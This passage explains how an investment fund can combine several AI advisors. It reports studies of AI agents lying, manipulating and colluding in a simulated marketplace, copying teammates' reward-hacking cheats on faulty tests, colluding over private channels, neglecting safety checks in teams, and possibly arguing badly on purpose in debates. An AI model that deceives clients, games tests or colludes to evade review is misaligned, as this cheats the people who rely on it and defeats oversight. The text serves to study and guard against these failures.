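Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared mistakes without knowing the right answer. The fund could ask both models whether a company is worth more than $100 million, then ask separately whether it is worth less. If both models say yes to both questions, they must have made the same mistake. But this test misses any mistake that the models make consistently, and a lying model would presumably keep its answers consistent.

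### Shared mistakes and shared betrayals

Two models can make the same mistakes because they learned from much of the same text, even if their makers have different interests and neither would help the other deceive a client. They can also make different mistakes on routine questions but share a hidden flaw that makes both give bad advice when the stakes are high. The studies above measure shared mistakes. Deliberate deception by several models at once is much harder to study, because researchers would need to observe them misleading the same client on the same decision.

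*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) comes closest to answering this question. It counted emails in a simulated marketplace that contained lies, manipulation or proposals to collude. The average rate was 15% for Anthropic's models, 12% for Google's and 11% for OpenAI's. Versions from the same company differed from one another far more than the companies' averages did, which is a reason to test each new version. The similar averages do not establish that models from different companies would misbehave on the same occasions.

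A flaw that two models share can matter a great deal even if it is rare. Suppose each model has a 1% chance of giving slanted advice on the $20 million decision. If those risks are independent, the chance that both do is 0.01%. If a fifth of each model's risk comes from a shared flaw, the chance is about 0.2%, twenty times higher. The shared flaw could come from training data, as in the *Phantom Transfer* experiments, from graders that reward the same bad habit, or from an outsider who tampers with both models.

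If only one model betrays the fund, the similarity between the two can help expose the betrayal. Suppose two honest models normally agree on 95 of 100 decisions. Disagreements are then rare enough for the fund to investigate every one, and a betrayal by one model is likely to cause a disagreement. If the models normally disagreed on 30 of 100, a betrayal would be harder to pick out.

But an advisor that knows the other's weaknesses can wait for a case the other will misjudge. In the market Zhang studied, a model that wanted to push an overpriced technology stock could have expected the other two to say "buy" as well. In the earlier example, future fees could outweigh a gain from betrayal of up to $4.5 million with one advisor and $6.75 million with two. That improvement disappears if the first advisor can always find a bad investment that the second would honestly approve.

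Differences in the models' aims may protect the fund better than differences in their knowledge. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) proves that several models with different wrong aims can together serve a user almost as well as a perfectly aligned one. The main condition is that some weighted mix of the models' aims comes close to what the user wants. If one model favors property too much and another too little, a mix of the two can match the fund's interests, as with opposed human experts, but no mix can if both favor it too much. A wider choice of models makes the condition easier to meet, but the fund would have to know the models' aims to be sure it is met.

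### Cheating spreads between agents

All of this assumes that the advisors work separately. When AI agents can see one another's work, one agent's misconduct can change how the others behave.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could still submit correct code or report the fault. Among agents using GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone. The rate was 94% when a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, and 4% when the record contained only honest work.

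Cheating spread even when a reviewer caught it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission, and that even a rejected one shows other agents a method that works. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

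Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. But once the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Agents that had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation were also more likely to cheat. On a new problem, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. Among fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Starting a new conversation would therefore reduce cheating here.

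Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so an institution shouldn't conclude that one company's models are immune. The agents that cheated in Vaid's study did so to pass a test, not to pursue a plan of their own, and every task involved programming. Still, a fund's archive of past reports resembles Vaid's shared record. If the archive contains an inflated valuation that the investment committee approved, a new advisor that reads it may learn that inflated valuations are acceptable.

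Cooperation between dishonest agents does not always spread to new situations. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) studied GPT-6 Luna agents that had fallen into the habit of approving each other's work. When the researchers had warned that work might be wrong, these agents accepted it in only 2 of 27 episodes, and fresh agents never did. Private contact may still be risky. In an exploratory test in *Colosseum* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini agents colluded more when given a private channel, although nobody had told them to collude.

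### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Honest agents can also fail as a team if each attends only to its own part. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) asked Claude models to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favor. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager divided it among eight programmers.

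With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How a model behaved alone, or on a different task, was therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies would behave.

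On the sepsis task, the teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data or to fix the dangers they found. Differences in testing, finding and fixing problems explained about 84% of the gap. Group chats and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's work.

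Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and each team consisted of copies of a single model, so mixed teams might behave differently. The finding fits what happens when two human approvers each assume the other has checked. If one model values a company, another checks its ownership and a third reviews its contracts, the fund needs someone responsible for judging whether the whole deal makes sense.

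### Making models argue

A fund that cannot find advisors with opposing interests can assign its advisors opposing sides. In 2018, AI researchers proposed having two models argue for different answers while a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate between AI advisors with 507 people and ten scientific and technological topics that few of them knew well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, one true and one false. Reading the debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%. Accuracy barely changed, from 51% to 49%, when people heard from a single advisor, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment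 of Controversial Claims* (2025), people also judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing one advisor, even if they began with strong opinions.

Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model gave mixed results. In one of Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Groups of AI judges did no better. But when several people judged a debate, a weighted vote raised their accuracy from 46% to 65%.

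*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found a likely reason for such mixed results. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own when it had a critic.

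Elasky and colleagues also found that letting the two sides answer each other made no measurable difference. A single independent critique provided most of the benefit. The fund could therefore ask one company's model for a recommendation and another company's model for the most serious flaws in that recommendation, then have an analyst check each flaw against the original documents.

Debate becomes less reliable as the debaters become more capable than the judge. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated that debate would succeed 52% of the time if the stronger system led by 400 Elo points, and less often for still stronger systems. In chess, which uses the same rating scale, a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. Debate may also be useful earlier, during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking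 in RLAIF* (2026) reports that models trained through debate exploited flaws in their grading less than models trained on ordinary AI feedback.

None of these debate tests gave a debater a secret reason to lose. If both debaters are copies of one model that is steering the fund toward a bad investment, the copy arguing against the investment could leave out the best objections. The fund should therefore use models from different companies, and occasionally test them with an investment that its staff already know has a serious flaw. It should stop relying on any critic that fails to report the flaw, whether the critic is incompetent or dishonest.

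### A procedure for consulting several models

The fund should first choose models of similar accuracy from separate providers. Two services with different names may run on the same model, so the fund should ask about shared base models and training data, as it would when replacing a model. It should also ask whether the same investor could profit from both models' advice.

The advisors should work from separate evidence where possible, since the same falsified accounts could fool both. One could study the accounts while the other estimates sales from customs records and customer interviews. If their conclusions differ, the fund can give each advisor the other's evidence and see whether they still disagree.

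Each model should start a new conversation, without access to the other's work or to an archive of earlier recommendations. The models should have no contact until the fund has recorded their first answers. The fund can then ask each model for one critique of the other's answer. It should keep the original answers and the revisions so that the board can see which answers changed and why.

At least one advisor should be a person who records a judgment before seeing what the models recommend. If that person's errors had a correlation of 0.2 with a model's, the two would count as about 1.7 independent advisors, compared with 1.2 for Spiro's three models. The real correlation could be higher, because people and models share some biases. Before ChatGPT existed, the Metaculus forecasters already tended to err on the same kinds of topics as Spiro's models, though that comparison covers only five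 categories. After recording a judgment, that person could also take responsibility for the whole recommendation and have the authority to stop the investment.

Finally, the fund should measure how often its advisors fail together. It could give them past investments whose results became known only after the models' training ended, and count how often each advisor was wrong, how often both advisors in each pair were wrong, and how often all were wrong. Even if the advisors never all fail on 60 cases, the true rate of joint failure could still be as high as 5%, an expected loss of $1 million on a $20 million decision. The fund should repeat the test whenever a provider updates its model, and vary the apparent stakes.

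If two models nearly always fail together, the fund should count them as one source and cap its total reliance on the pair, as bank regulators cap a bank's total lending to connected borrowers.
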